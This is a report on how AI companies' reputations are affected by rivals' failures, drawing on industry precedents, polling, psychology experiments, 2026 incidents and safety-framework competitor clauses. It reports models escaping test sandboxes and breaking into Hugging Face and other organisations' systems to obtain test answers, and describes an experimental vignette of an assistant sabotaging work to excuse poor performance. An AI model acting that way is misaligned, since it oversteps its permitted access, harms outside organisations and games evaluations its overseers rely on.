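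The benefit of joining therefore went largely to other companies, including those that stayed out. This is a problem for anyone setting up a similar scheme for AI, because a developer may not want to pay for a programme that mainly protects its competitors.

One possible explanation is that members told people more about their plants. They had to inform their neighbours about the risks and gave thousands of tours. Someone who already knows that a plant has occasional small accidents learns little from the next one, and has less reason to worry about similar plants. Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, so this is a guess. Better safety is a less likely explanation. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that King's other research found the programme had not improved members' conduct.

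An earlier study of the same industry, Barnett's *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush* (2007), reached a different conclusion about who benefits. Chemical companies' share prices fluctuated more after Bhopal. The fluctuations later decreased for members of Responsible Care, but not for non-members.

Both findings may be correct because they measure different things. A steadier share price suggests that investors are generally less uncertain about a company, but the price could still fall in the five days after a rival's accident. Companies also chose whether to join the programme, and members tended to be larger, so some of the difference in price fluctuations may have had little to do with membership. A trade association could reasonably tell AI developers that joining might reassure investors, but not that it would protect their companies when another one fails.

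#### How far to trust the figures

Barnett and King's model explains only 1% to 2% of the variation in abnormal returns. The average effect may still be right, because share prices also respond to many other kinds of news. But the averages are little help in predicting how a particular company's shares will respond to a particular accident. The abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points, about nine times the average loss after Bhopal.

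The 0.3% figure for the years before Bhopal is the least certain. Only about 4% of the analysis's 30,751 company-accident pairs come from that period, so the figure probably depends on a handful of accidents. Many companies' shares also react to the same accident on the same days, so thousands of pairs contain much less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would.

It's also hard to be sure that Responsible Care caused the improvement after 1989. Barnett and King tested whether people had begun to forget Bhopal and found no clear evidence for that. The result for accidents at members' plants also remained when they allowed for differences between years. But this was one programme in one industry, and members were not a random selection of companies. The increase after Bhopal is easier to believe, because it fits what people in the industry said at the time. Insurers, for example,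 were refusing to cover even chemical operations that posed no danger to the public.

Other crises had similar effects. Barnett and King cite research showing that the shares of American electric utilities fell after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. They also cite an estimate that makers of non-prescription medicines lost $4.06 billion after someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. Tylenol's maker didn't poison the capsules, so a company can damage its competitors without being careless.

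### Car recalls and the Volkswagen scandal

Estimates of how much product recalls hurt rivals depend heavily on the method, even though recalls happen often enough that they should be a good way to measure this harm. The best-known study, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985), found that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% on average. The effect was even stronger for cars. When Ford or Chrysler announced a recall, General Motors lost more than the company recalling its cars.

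That last result is suspicious because carmakers announced recalls so often that one company's recall could easily coincide with another's. If General Motors and Ford announced recalls in the same week, an event study could wrongly include the effect of General Motors' own recall in the harm attributed to Ford's.

Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car data using only recalls that didn't overlap with others, and found that the effect on rivals was no longer significant. Both studies' results appear below as Stephan reports them, together with his own.

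| Study | Car recalls | Average change in the recalling company's shares | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63, from 1975 to 1981 | −2.48% | Significant losses |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29 from the same period | −0.31%, not significant | Not significant |
| Stephan | 201 large recalls, from 1980 to 2016 | +0.3%, not significant | Not measured |

Hoffer and colleagues studied only 29 recalls, so they could have missed a small effect on rivals. But the estimated loss to the recalling companies themselves fell to about an eighth of the original estimate. If investors hardly react to a company's own recall, they have little reason to sell its competitors' shares. Stephan suggests that investors now expect recalls and account for them in advance. Routine recalls are therefore poor evidence that one AI company's failure will hurt the others. Minor faults in AI models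 may also become so familiar that nobody draws conclusions about the industry from them.

A scandal that surprises people can do far more damage. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimate that the scandal reduced the value buyers placed on other German carmakers' vehicles by $2,057 on average, which lowered those companies' annual sales by 34.6%.

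The researchers used two methods. One, difference-in-differences, compares the change in sales in the affected group with the change in a group that should not have been affected. For instance, if sales of German cars fell by 10% while sales of other cars rose by 2%, the estimated effect would be a fall of 12 percentage points. This comparison accounts for changes that affect all carmakers, such as a recession.

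The comparison can exaggerate the damage if buyers switch from one group to the other. A customer who buys a Japanese car instead of a German one lowers German sales and raises Japanese sales, so the switch counts twice in the difference between the groups. This is a good reason to also use a model of what buyers want, as the researchers did.

The finding matters for AI because the harm fell on companies from the same country. Not all German carmakers had cheated as Volkswagen had, but many buyers evidently thought of them as a group. People could also group AI developers by nationality, or by whether they release their models' weights. In that case, a scandal at Z.ai might hurt Moonshot, another Chinese open-weight developer, much more than OpenAI. A careful company that wants to know which rivals could damage its reputation should therefore find out which ones its customers associate it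 with, since these may not be its closest competitors.

### Experiments on how people judge AI

Unlike share prices and sales, psychology experiments can show what people think when they hear about a failure. Researchers tell some people about a harmful act and others about a harmless one, then ask both groups what they think of everyone else of the same kind.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) measured this in two online experiments with Americans. In the first, 720 participants read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In the harmful version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its colleagues' work, and many employees got into trouble for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

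Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and did the same for chatbot or human assistants in general. They also rated how likely each was to act morally and how much it deserved moral concern.

The second experiment had 684 participants and used the same story with three changes. The assistant had a name, Ezal, which the researchers chose because it didn't sound strongly human or strongly artificial. Participants rated AIs and humans in general instead of assistants. Every participant rated both groups, whichever kind of assistant they had read about.

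The average ratings for immoral behaviour were:

| Experiment | Who participants rated | After the neutral act | After the harmful act | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| First | Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| First | The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| First | Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| Second | Ezal, as an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
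| Second | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Second | Ezal, as a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
| Second | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's behaviour lowered people's opinion of all similar assistants, whether that assistant was a chatbot or a human. The effect was somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, the AI's behaviour still affected opinions of all AIs, while the human's had almost no effect on opinions of humanity.

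Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it applies only to how much opinions changed. Participants started with a much lower opinion of humans than of AIs, and even after reading about the AI's sabotage, they thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general.

It's also unclear why the result for humans changed between the experiments. The name may have made Ezal seem more like an individual. But "humans in general" is also a far larger and more varied group than human assistants, and rating humans alongside AIs may have reminded participants how different people are. The harm to opinions of AI spread even though Ezal had a name, so a company can't conclude that giving its chatbot a distinctive name would protect it from other chatbots' failures.

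*The AI Double Standard* also describes an earlier set of 13 experiments by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, with more than 3,000 participants. Participants read about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes, made by either an AI or a person. A mistake by an AI lowered their opinion of other AIs with similar duties more than a mistake by a person lowered their opinion of other people. They also saw algorithms as more alike than people are, which would explain the difference.

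These results fit Tirole's theory quite well. People who can't tell AI systems apart use what one of them did to predict what the others will do. But Manoli and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and humans when the groups were equally narrow, so people may generalise this way about any group that seems uniform, not just AI.

### Why this doesn't settle the question for AI companies

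None of these experiments asked people to judge one AI company by what another had done. Manoli and colleagues' participants read about an unbranded assistant, then rated all chatbots or all AIs. Someone who thinks worse of AI in general may still trust a particular developer. In Longoni, Cian and Kyung's experiments, the other AIs were systems with similar duties, not rival companies' products.

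The harmful act was also unusual because the assistant sabotaged the office on purpose. Participants rated the assistant's morals, but a customer who hears that a chatbot has leaked private messages might instead blame its developer's poor security and ask whether other developers are more careful. Opinions may also fade over time, and participants gave their ratings only right after reading the story.

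Manoli and colleagues suspect that people lump AIs together partly because they don't know them well enough to tell them apart. The participants had only moderate contact with AI, averaging about 2.3 on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (daily). Someone who uses two companies' models every day might distinguish between them better than someone who has only read about chatbots in the news.

An industry body could test the question more directly by randomly dividing people into two groups and telling one about a safety failure at company A and the other about something unremarkable at the same company. Everyone would then say how much they trust company B and choose whether to buy its product. A's failure would have hurt B if the people told about it were less willing to buy than the other group, and helped B if they were more willing.

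The same experiment could show how a careful company can limit the harm. Some participants could learn that B had passed an outside inspection, and others that it came from a different country or used a different underlying model, to see which information reduced the harm to B most. Manoli and colleagues calculated that they needed 787 people in four groups for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, so a test with more versions would probably need several thousand. The test should also question participants again a few weeks later.

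After a rival's failure, a developer could also check its own records, comparing cancellations and new subscriptions with those in previous weeks, and ask people why they left or joined. It should count cancellations and new subscriptions separately, because new customers from the rival could hide the loss of existing ones who had stopped trusting AI.

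## Tracing how failures at single AI companies affected the others

Three recent cases offer more direct evidence than studies of chemical accidents and car recalls, which can't settle whether AI companies suffer for each other's failures. In early 2026 people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Since 2024 families have sued several companies over chatbots' alleged role in the suicides of young people. From July to October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed incidents in which their models had acted outside the limits of tests, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers.

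For each case, a regulator or a rival would want to know whether people lost trust in companies that weren't involved, whom officials investigated, and whether the rules that followed also applied to the uninvolved companies.

### Ten brands, one year apart

The polling company Morning Consult regularly asks Americans how much they trust various brands to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results for ten AI brands. Net trust is the percentage of adults who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it.

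| Brand | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 | Adults with no opinion, March and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | +6.0 | 47% |
| Anthropic | +1.4 | 73% |
| Apple Intelligence | +1.2 | Not given |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.6 | 47% |
| DeepSeek | −1.5 | 68% |
| OpenAI | −2.2 | 44% |
| Character.AI | −2.5 | 64% |
| Meta AI | −5.0 | 32% |
| Perplexity | −5.4 | 68% |
| xAI | −5.5 | 80% |

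The period covers the Grok scandal and many of the chatbot lawsuits, but it ended before the first of the 2026 break-ins became public. A simple subtraction gives a rough idea of how much of a company's loss was its own:

Change specific to a company = its change − average change at the other companies

The other nine brands lost 1.0 points on average, so about 4.5 points of xAI's 5.5-point loss were specific to xAI. The same calculation gives a company-specific loss of 1.2 points for Character.AI and 0.9 for OpenAI.

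Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. Even with 5,000, chance could easily move OpenAI's net trust by almost 3 points between two months and Anthropic's by 2, so the changes in their figures may be sampling noise. Chance is unlikely to explain xAI's fall, even with only 700 people surveyed. But Perplexity, an AI search company that had no scandal on the scale of Grok's, lost almost as much net trust.

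### Grok and the sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women to make them look nearly naked. Many of the results appeared publicly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that seemed to show children. Its definition of "sexualised" included images of people in underwear or swimwear. In January X limited the feature to paying subscribers, then blocked such edits of real people.

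Officials directed their actions at the companies responsible rather than at other AI developers. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and the European Commission each opened an investigation of X. French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images.

Ofcom said it could not investigate images made with the separate Grok app because Britain's Online Safety Act covered only some chatbots. In February 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that the government would extend the law's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. The duties would then apply even to companies whose products had never made such images, although companies that already blocked them would have little to change.

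The American law that requires websites to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request was not a response to Grok. Websites had to comply from May 2026, but Congress had passed the law a year earlier.

People seem to have blamed Grok more than its rivals. In Britain, YouGov gave Grok an average impression score of −22.4, on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with −1.2 for AI companies in general. This is a single reading, and YouGov can't separate the effect of the scandals from the effect of people's opinion of Musk.

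Laughlin's international figures are more useful for judging the effect on rivals. In Indonesia, which had blocked Grok, net trust in ChatGPT rose by 11.0 points between April 2025 and April 2026, and net trust in Gemini rose by 19.6. In Britain, trust in both rose by 4.6 points. In France, it rose by 4.7 points for ChatGPT and 9.6 for Gemini. Figures taken a year apart could miss a short dip in January, and trust might have risen faster without the scandal. But a lasting loss of trust in all chatbots should have shown up in these figures.

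Four in five American adults had no opinion of xAI, and some of them probably knew Grok without knowing which company made it. A poll that asked about Grok by name might have found a much larger fall.

### Chatbots and harm to children

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in August 2025. The same month, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta said it had removed the passages. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

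In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested their chatbots and protected children: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, its owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Anthropic did not receive an order. The FTC uses such orders to study an industry, and it did not accuse any of the seven of breaking the law. But answering the orders takes time and money, and they went to some companies that neither Garcia nor the Raine family had sued.

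California's companion-chatbot law went further. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit but before the Raine family's. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required companies to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If a company knows a user is a child, it must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is software and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

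The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and exempts those that only do jobs such as customer service. A start-up with a companion chatbot therefore has the same duties as Character.AI, even if nobody has ever complained about it. A company that sells only customer service software has no duties under the law, however careless it is. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed this one, because he thought it might keep children from using chatbots altogether.

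These cases had no clear effect on trust. The average net trust of Morning Consult's ten AI brands rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 in October, a period that includes the Raine lawsuit, the FTC's orders and the signing of California's law. It then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin links the decline to several kinds of bad news in late 2025, including layoffs that companies attributed to AI, fake images, and mental-health and privacy incidents at well-known chatbots, but a monthly average can't show which mattered most.

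The differences in trust between companies don't match the accusations either. Google was a defendant in Garcia's case and its parent company received an FTC order, yet Gemini gained more trust than any other brand. Parents may have reacted more strongly than adults in general, but Laughlin breaks down the results by age, income and politics, not by parental status.

### The incidents of July to October 2026

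The third case began at OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2026), several of its models left a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test. Other companies then reported incidents of their own:

| Company | Made public | What happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 21 | Models broke into Hugging Face and used accounts at four other services | Hugging Face had reported an attack, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source |
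| Anthropic | July 30 | Models gained access to the systems of three organisations | Anthropic reviewed its old tests after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Google | September 18 | A model gained access to the systems of three companies | The Wall Street Journal reported it and Google confirmed it |
| OpenAI | September | A research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI disclosed it |
| Anthropic | October 9 | Models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies | Anthropic published a report |

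In the most serious incident described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a Claude model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's account that the model did no damage and stopped when it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. Anthropic's October report is called *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

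There was at least one more case, which is harder to attribute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model on August 4. The institute ran the test in which they occurred and had deliberately given the model internet access.

The companies' explanations tend to limit their own blame. Anthropic stresses that its incidents were "quite different" from OpenAI's and describes them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in how its models behave. Google also doesn't consider its incidents misalignment, meaning a model pursuing something its developer didn't intend. These descriptions may be right, but each company had a commercial reason to distance itself from the others.

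Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that "we can't trust [AI companies] completely" about their models' safety (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI did let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assess its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident.

#### A failure with a shared cause

The later disclosures also stemmed from problems at a shared supplier, not only from damage that spread from OpenAI. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular, an outside security firm, ran Google's tests, and that similar problems at Irregular had affected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Hugging Face incident was separate, because it happened in OpenAI's own tests. Careful companies can therefore fail together if they hire the same supplier, even if none of them copies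 a careless rival.

OpenAI's disclosure also did some good by leading Anthropic to check 141,006 old test runs, stop all its cybersecurity tests and encourage other developers to do similar reviews. Without the disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find its own incidents.

However, the companies were not equally open about their incidents. Irregular said that in late July it had notified all the companies involved, but Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks later, only after a newspaper had reported them. In August, a ranking by disclosed incidents would have put Google ahead of Anthropic, although each had gained access to three organisations' systems.

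#### The nine days that could answer the question

The shared cause makes polls from later in the year hard to interpret. If trust in Anthropic fell between July and October, people may have been reacting to OpenAI's failure, to Anthropic's own, or to both. July 21 to July 30 was the only period when the public knew about OpenAI's incident but not yet about Anthropic's. A fall in trust in Anthropic or Google during those nine days would be much better evidence that OpenAI's failure had hurt them.

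YouGov collects opinions of brands every day, so it could make this comparison with data it already has. Nine days may be too few for a precise answer, particularly for Anthropic, which many Americans don't know. The period would also miss any slower reaction.

### What people thought after the incidents

The polls from late 2026 mostly covered AI in general, or covered particular companies only once. They show widespread distrust but can't show that the incidents caused it.

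In a Reuters/Ipsos survey in September, nearly three in four Americans said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). More than half thought slowing AI development would be good. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) found more negative than positive views in all five surveys it compared. It also found that wording matters a good deal, because many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. A regulator should therefore compare a survey only with earlier rounds that asked the same question.

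One survey that repeated its question found that opinion of AI had improved. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September, compared with 46% and 45% in the first five days of October. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all disclosed break-ins. The change may be partly chance, and there is no reading from before July to compare it with, but it doesn't look like a steady collapse in opinion of AI.

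Anthropic had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, but more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). About 70% distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The pollsters asked in August, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's first disclosures, but gave no earlier figures for comparison. Many of those young people probably knew little about Amodei, since 73% of adults had no opinion of Anthropic in the spring.

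This fits Tirole's theory that outsiders with little information judge individuals by their group. It would also fit a general dislike of rich technology executives, which has nothing to do with safety.

### Jobs, electricity and the companies' own warnings

Most of the increase in distrust came before the 2026 break-ins. In 2021, the Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The share had reached half by April 2026, when Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) appeared, and it was 52% in the Pew survey that Roser cites.

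Local opposition to data centres grew quickly just before the first disclosure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026, and largely the same people again between June 16 and July 19. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results:

| Opinion | February–March | June–July | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
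|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |
| Government regulation of AI has been too weak | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| AI will have a negative effect on the country | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |

Only the change in the first row is statistically significant. People became much more hostile to data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI, and two-thirds already wanted more regulation. If researchers had measured only hostility to data centres, once before July 21 and once in the autumn, they could easily have attributed to OpenAI's incident an increase that was already under way.

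Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) described a growing backlash in May over jobs, electricity prices, inequality and the environment. In Laughlin's survey that month, 38% of Americans agreed that AI companies' products threaten people's jobs, and 39% agreed that people have used them to spread misinformation. Only 20% saw a real risk that the products would end human civilisation. A safety failure may add to these worries, but a company that avoided every safety failure would still face most of them.

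AI companies also damage their own reputations by warning about their products. Fortune (2026) linked public anxiety in March to predictions of job losses, including an Anthropic report on how much office work AI could in theory already do. Axios reported that Altman dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fear-based marketing". Even if they are accurate, warnings from a careful company that has caused no harm can reduce trust in every developer, including those that stay silent.

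Politics also explains part of the pattern. Laughlin reports that net trust in AI brands among Democrats fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 the following April, while among Republicans it stayed near 18. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in May 2026. Both groups could read the same news about chatbots and fake images, but Democrats may have taken those failures more seriously, or may have come to associate AI companies with President Trump.

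Local conditions also seem to affect trust. In the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT fell in the United States, Canada and Australia but rose in the other 12 countries for which Laughlin gives a change. People in all 15 countries used much the same product, so ChatGPT's own faults can't easily explain why trust fell in some and rose in others.

### Rivals that gained

Some companies did better while others lost support. YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) covers Americans who had used generative AI in the previous 30 days. Of these, 33.7% preferred ChatGPT, 18.2% Gemini and 6.1% Claude. YouGov (2026) also shows how the figures changed between February and July:

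| AI tool | Change in the share of users who prefer it |
|---|---|
| Gemini | +6.8 points |
| Microsoft Copilot | +3.0 points |
| Claude | +0.8 points |
| ChatGPT | −5.9 points |

OpenAI disclosed its break-in on July 21, when the period was nearly over, so these figures don't show that it helped Google. YouGov notes that Google had been making Gemini more visible in its other products and had announced new models, which could explain the gain on their own. People had not necessarily turned against ChatGPT either, despite its loss. Around July, its impression score among Americans who knew the brand was 22.4, compared with 15.2 for Claude and 10.4 for the average AI brand, according to YouGov.

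Preference is also a poor measure of trust in the whole industry, because the survey covers only recent users and so drops anyone who gives up AI over a scandal. If some ChatGPT users switched to Gemini while other people stopped using AI altogether, the table would show only the switch to Gemini.

When one AI company fails, its competitors can gain customers and also arguments for their own approach. Hugging Face promotes openly available AI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help after the break-in. But he also said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If business customers agree with him, the failures of companies with closed models could benefit open-weight developers, including some with weaker safeguards.

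### The political response

Commentators quickly cited the Hugging Face incident to argue for rules that would bind the whole industry. Carson (2026), who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, used it in *The people building the most powerful AI* to call for compulsory incident reports and independent audits at all frontier companies. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, also treats the events at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as a single failure, and mentions a Senate bill that would require developers to ensure their systems can be shut down.

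The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in July that security worries about advanced AI had prompted the White House to intervene before the incidents.

Distrust also made it harder for companies to propose a solution. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, endorsed a possible pause in AI development. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, describes how critics suspected the companies of trying to preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker accepted that Amodei was sincere but noted that his proposals would also help his business. Some critics also distrusted the independent groups that might check the companies' work, because the groups' staff and funders had links to the industry. A careful developer that asks for stricter rules may therefore face the same suspicion as a careless one.

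The FTC's next step was narrower than its 2025 orders. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation had begun in the summer. These two companies had published the most about their own incidents, so the subpoenas give other companies a reason to worry about being equally open. However, the FTC also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

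Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The second of the three cases therefore featured more clearly in the campaign than the break-ins did. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that AI decided few contests outside local races and ballot measures, but that strong federal legislation had become much more likely. As of early December, no major federal proposal on frontier AI had become law, so the break-ins had not yet led to new national rules for companies that weren't at fault.

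Voters imposed more immediate limits on data centres, siding against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. These votes can restrict careful and careless AI companies alike, because both need computing power and a better safety record doesn't lower local electricity bills.

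## Deciding what to do when a rival has weaker safeguards

Safeguards cost a developer money, slow its work and sometimes drive away customers. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring needs about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that skips it can do about a fifth more work on the same machines. If that rival's model is just as capable, and people can already misuse it, the careful company's managers may wonder what their extra spending achieves.

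Stronger safeguards at the more careful company may do very little to prevent deliberate misuse. Suppose two companies' models are equally capable, and their safeguards score 8 and 3 on the arbitrary scale used earlier. An attacker who compares them will choose the model that scores 3, so the public's protection is 3 whether the careful company improves to 9 or drops to 4. On this reasoning, the careful company could save the money it would have spent on better safeguards, or spend it on something that protects people more.

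### How this reasoning entered company policies

Companies make this argument in terms of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the think tank GovAI, notes that a company can measure this added risk against what people can do without AI, the models of an earlier year, its own previous model or a competitor's model. Only the comparison with competitors lets one company's carelessness change what another considers acceptable. By October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks made that comparison, some only by implication.

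Comparing a company's safeguards with those of a less careful rival is unusual in other industries. European transport regulation, for example, includes the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

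Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company take a rival's weaker safeguards into account only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, the company would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments. The October 2024 version dropped the emergency requirement. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if any other developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

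OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI set these conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
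- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition stops two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other. But it sets no margin, so a company scoring 8 could drop to 3.1 if its rival scored 3.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower one that lets it adjust the security of a model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

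Meta's framework takes the idea furthest, because a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Taken literally, this rule means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would reach the threshold, because an attacker without one could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies this in practice.

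### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The competitor clause was an exception to that promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced the promise itself.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will argue for the industry-wide measures but won't commit to following them alone. The difference matters most for security. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to resist even well-resourced attackers. This would probably require the security level that the research organisation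 RAND calls SL4, which should stop most operations by the world's leading cyber powers. For such a model, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use, and to advise governments on the most worrying threats.

The company's reason, quoted at the start, was that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

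Anthropic also set rules for its own use of marginal risk. They apply if AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because competitors' systems are dangerous anyway. It must then publish how its models and precautions compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the decision. These rules make it easier for outsiders to challenge Anthropic's argument, but they do not cap the risk.

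GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* cautiously accepts the change, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What Anthropic still promises

The promises that depend on competitors are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). This version took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest when it updated its policy page on December 2.

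The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. The appendix leaves one important situation uncovered:

| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model | Promise to delay |
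|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is no longer significant |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with one, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until Anthropic's precautions are at least as good as theirs |
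| A close race in which at least one such competitor is careless, or can't show that it is careful | None |

The promise in the middle row therefore stops applying if even one competitor is careless, unless that competitor's models are far behind. A careful competitor that keeps its precautions secret has the same effect, since Anthropic would lack strong evidence of them.

The condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of competitors grows. If each competitor independently has a 90% chance of having strong precautions, the chance that all of them do is 66% with four competitors and 43% with eight.

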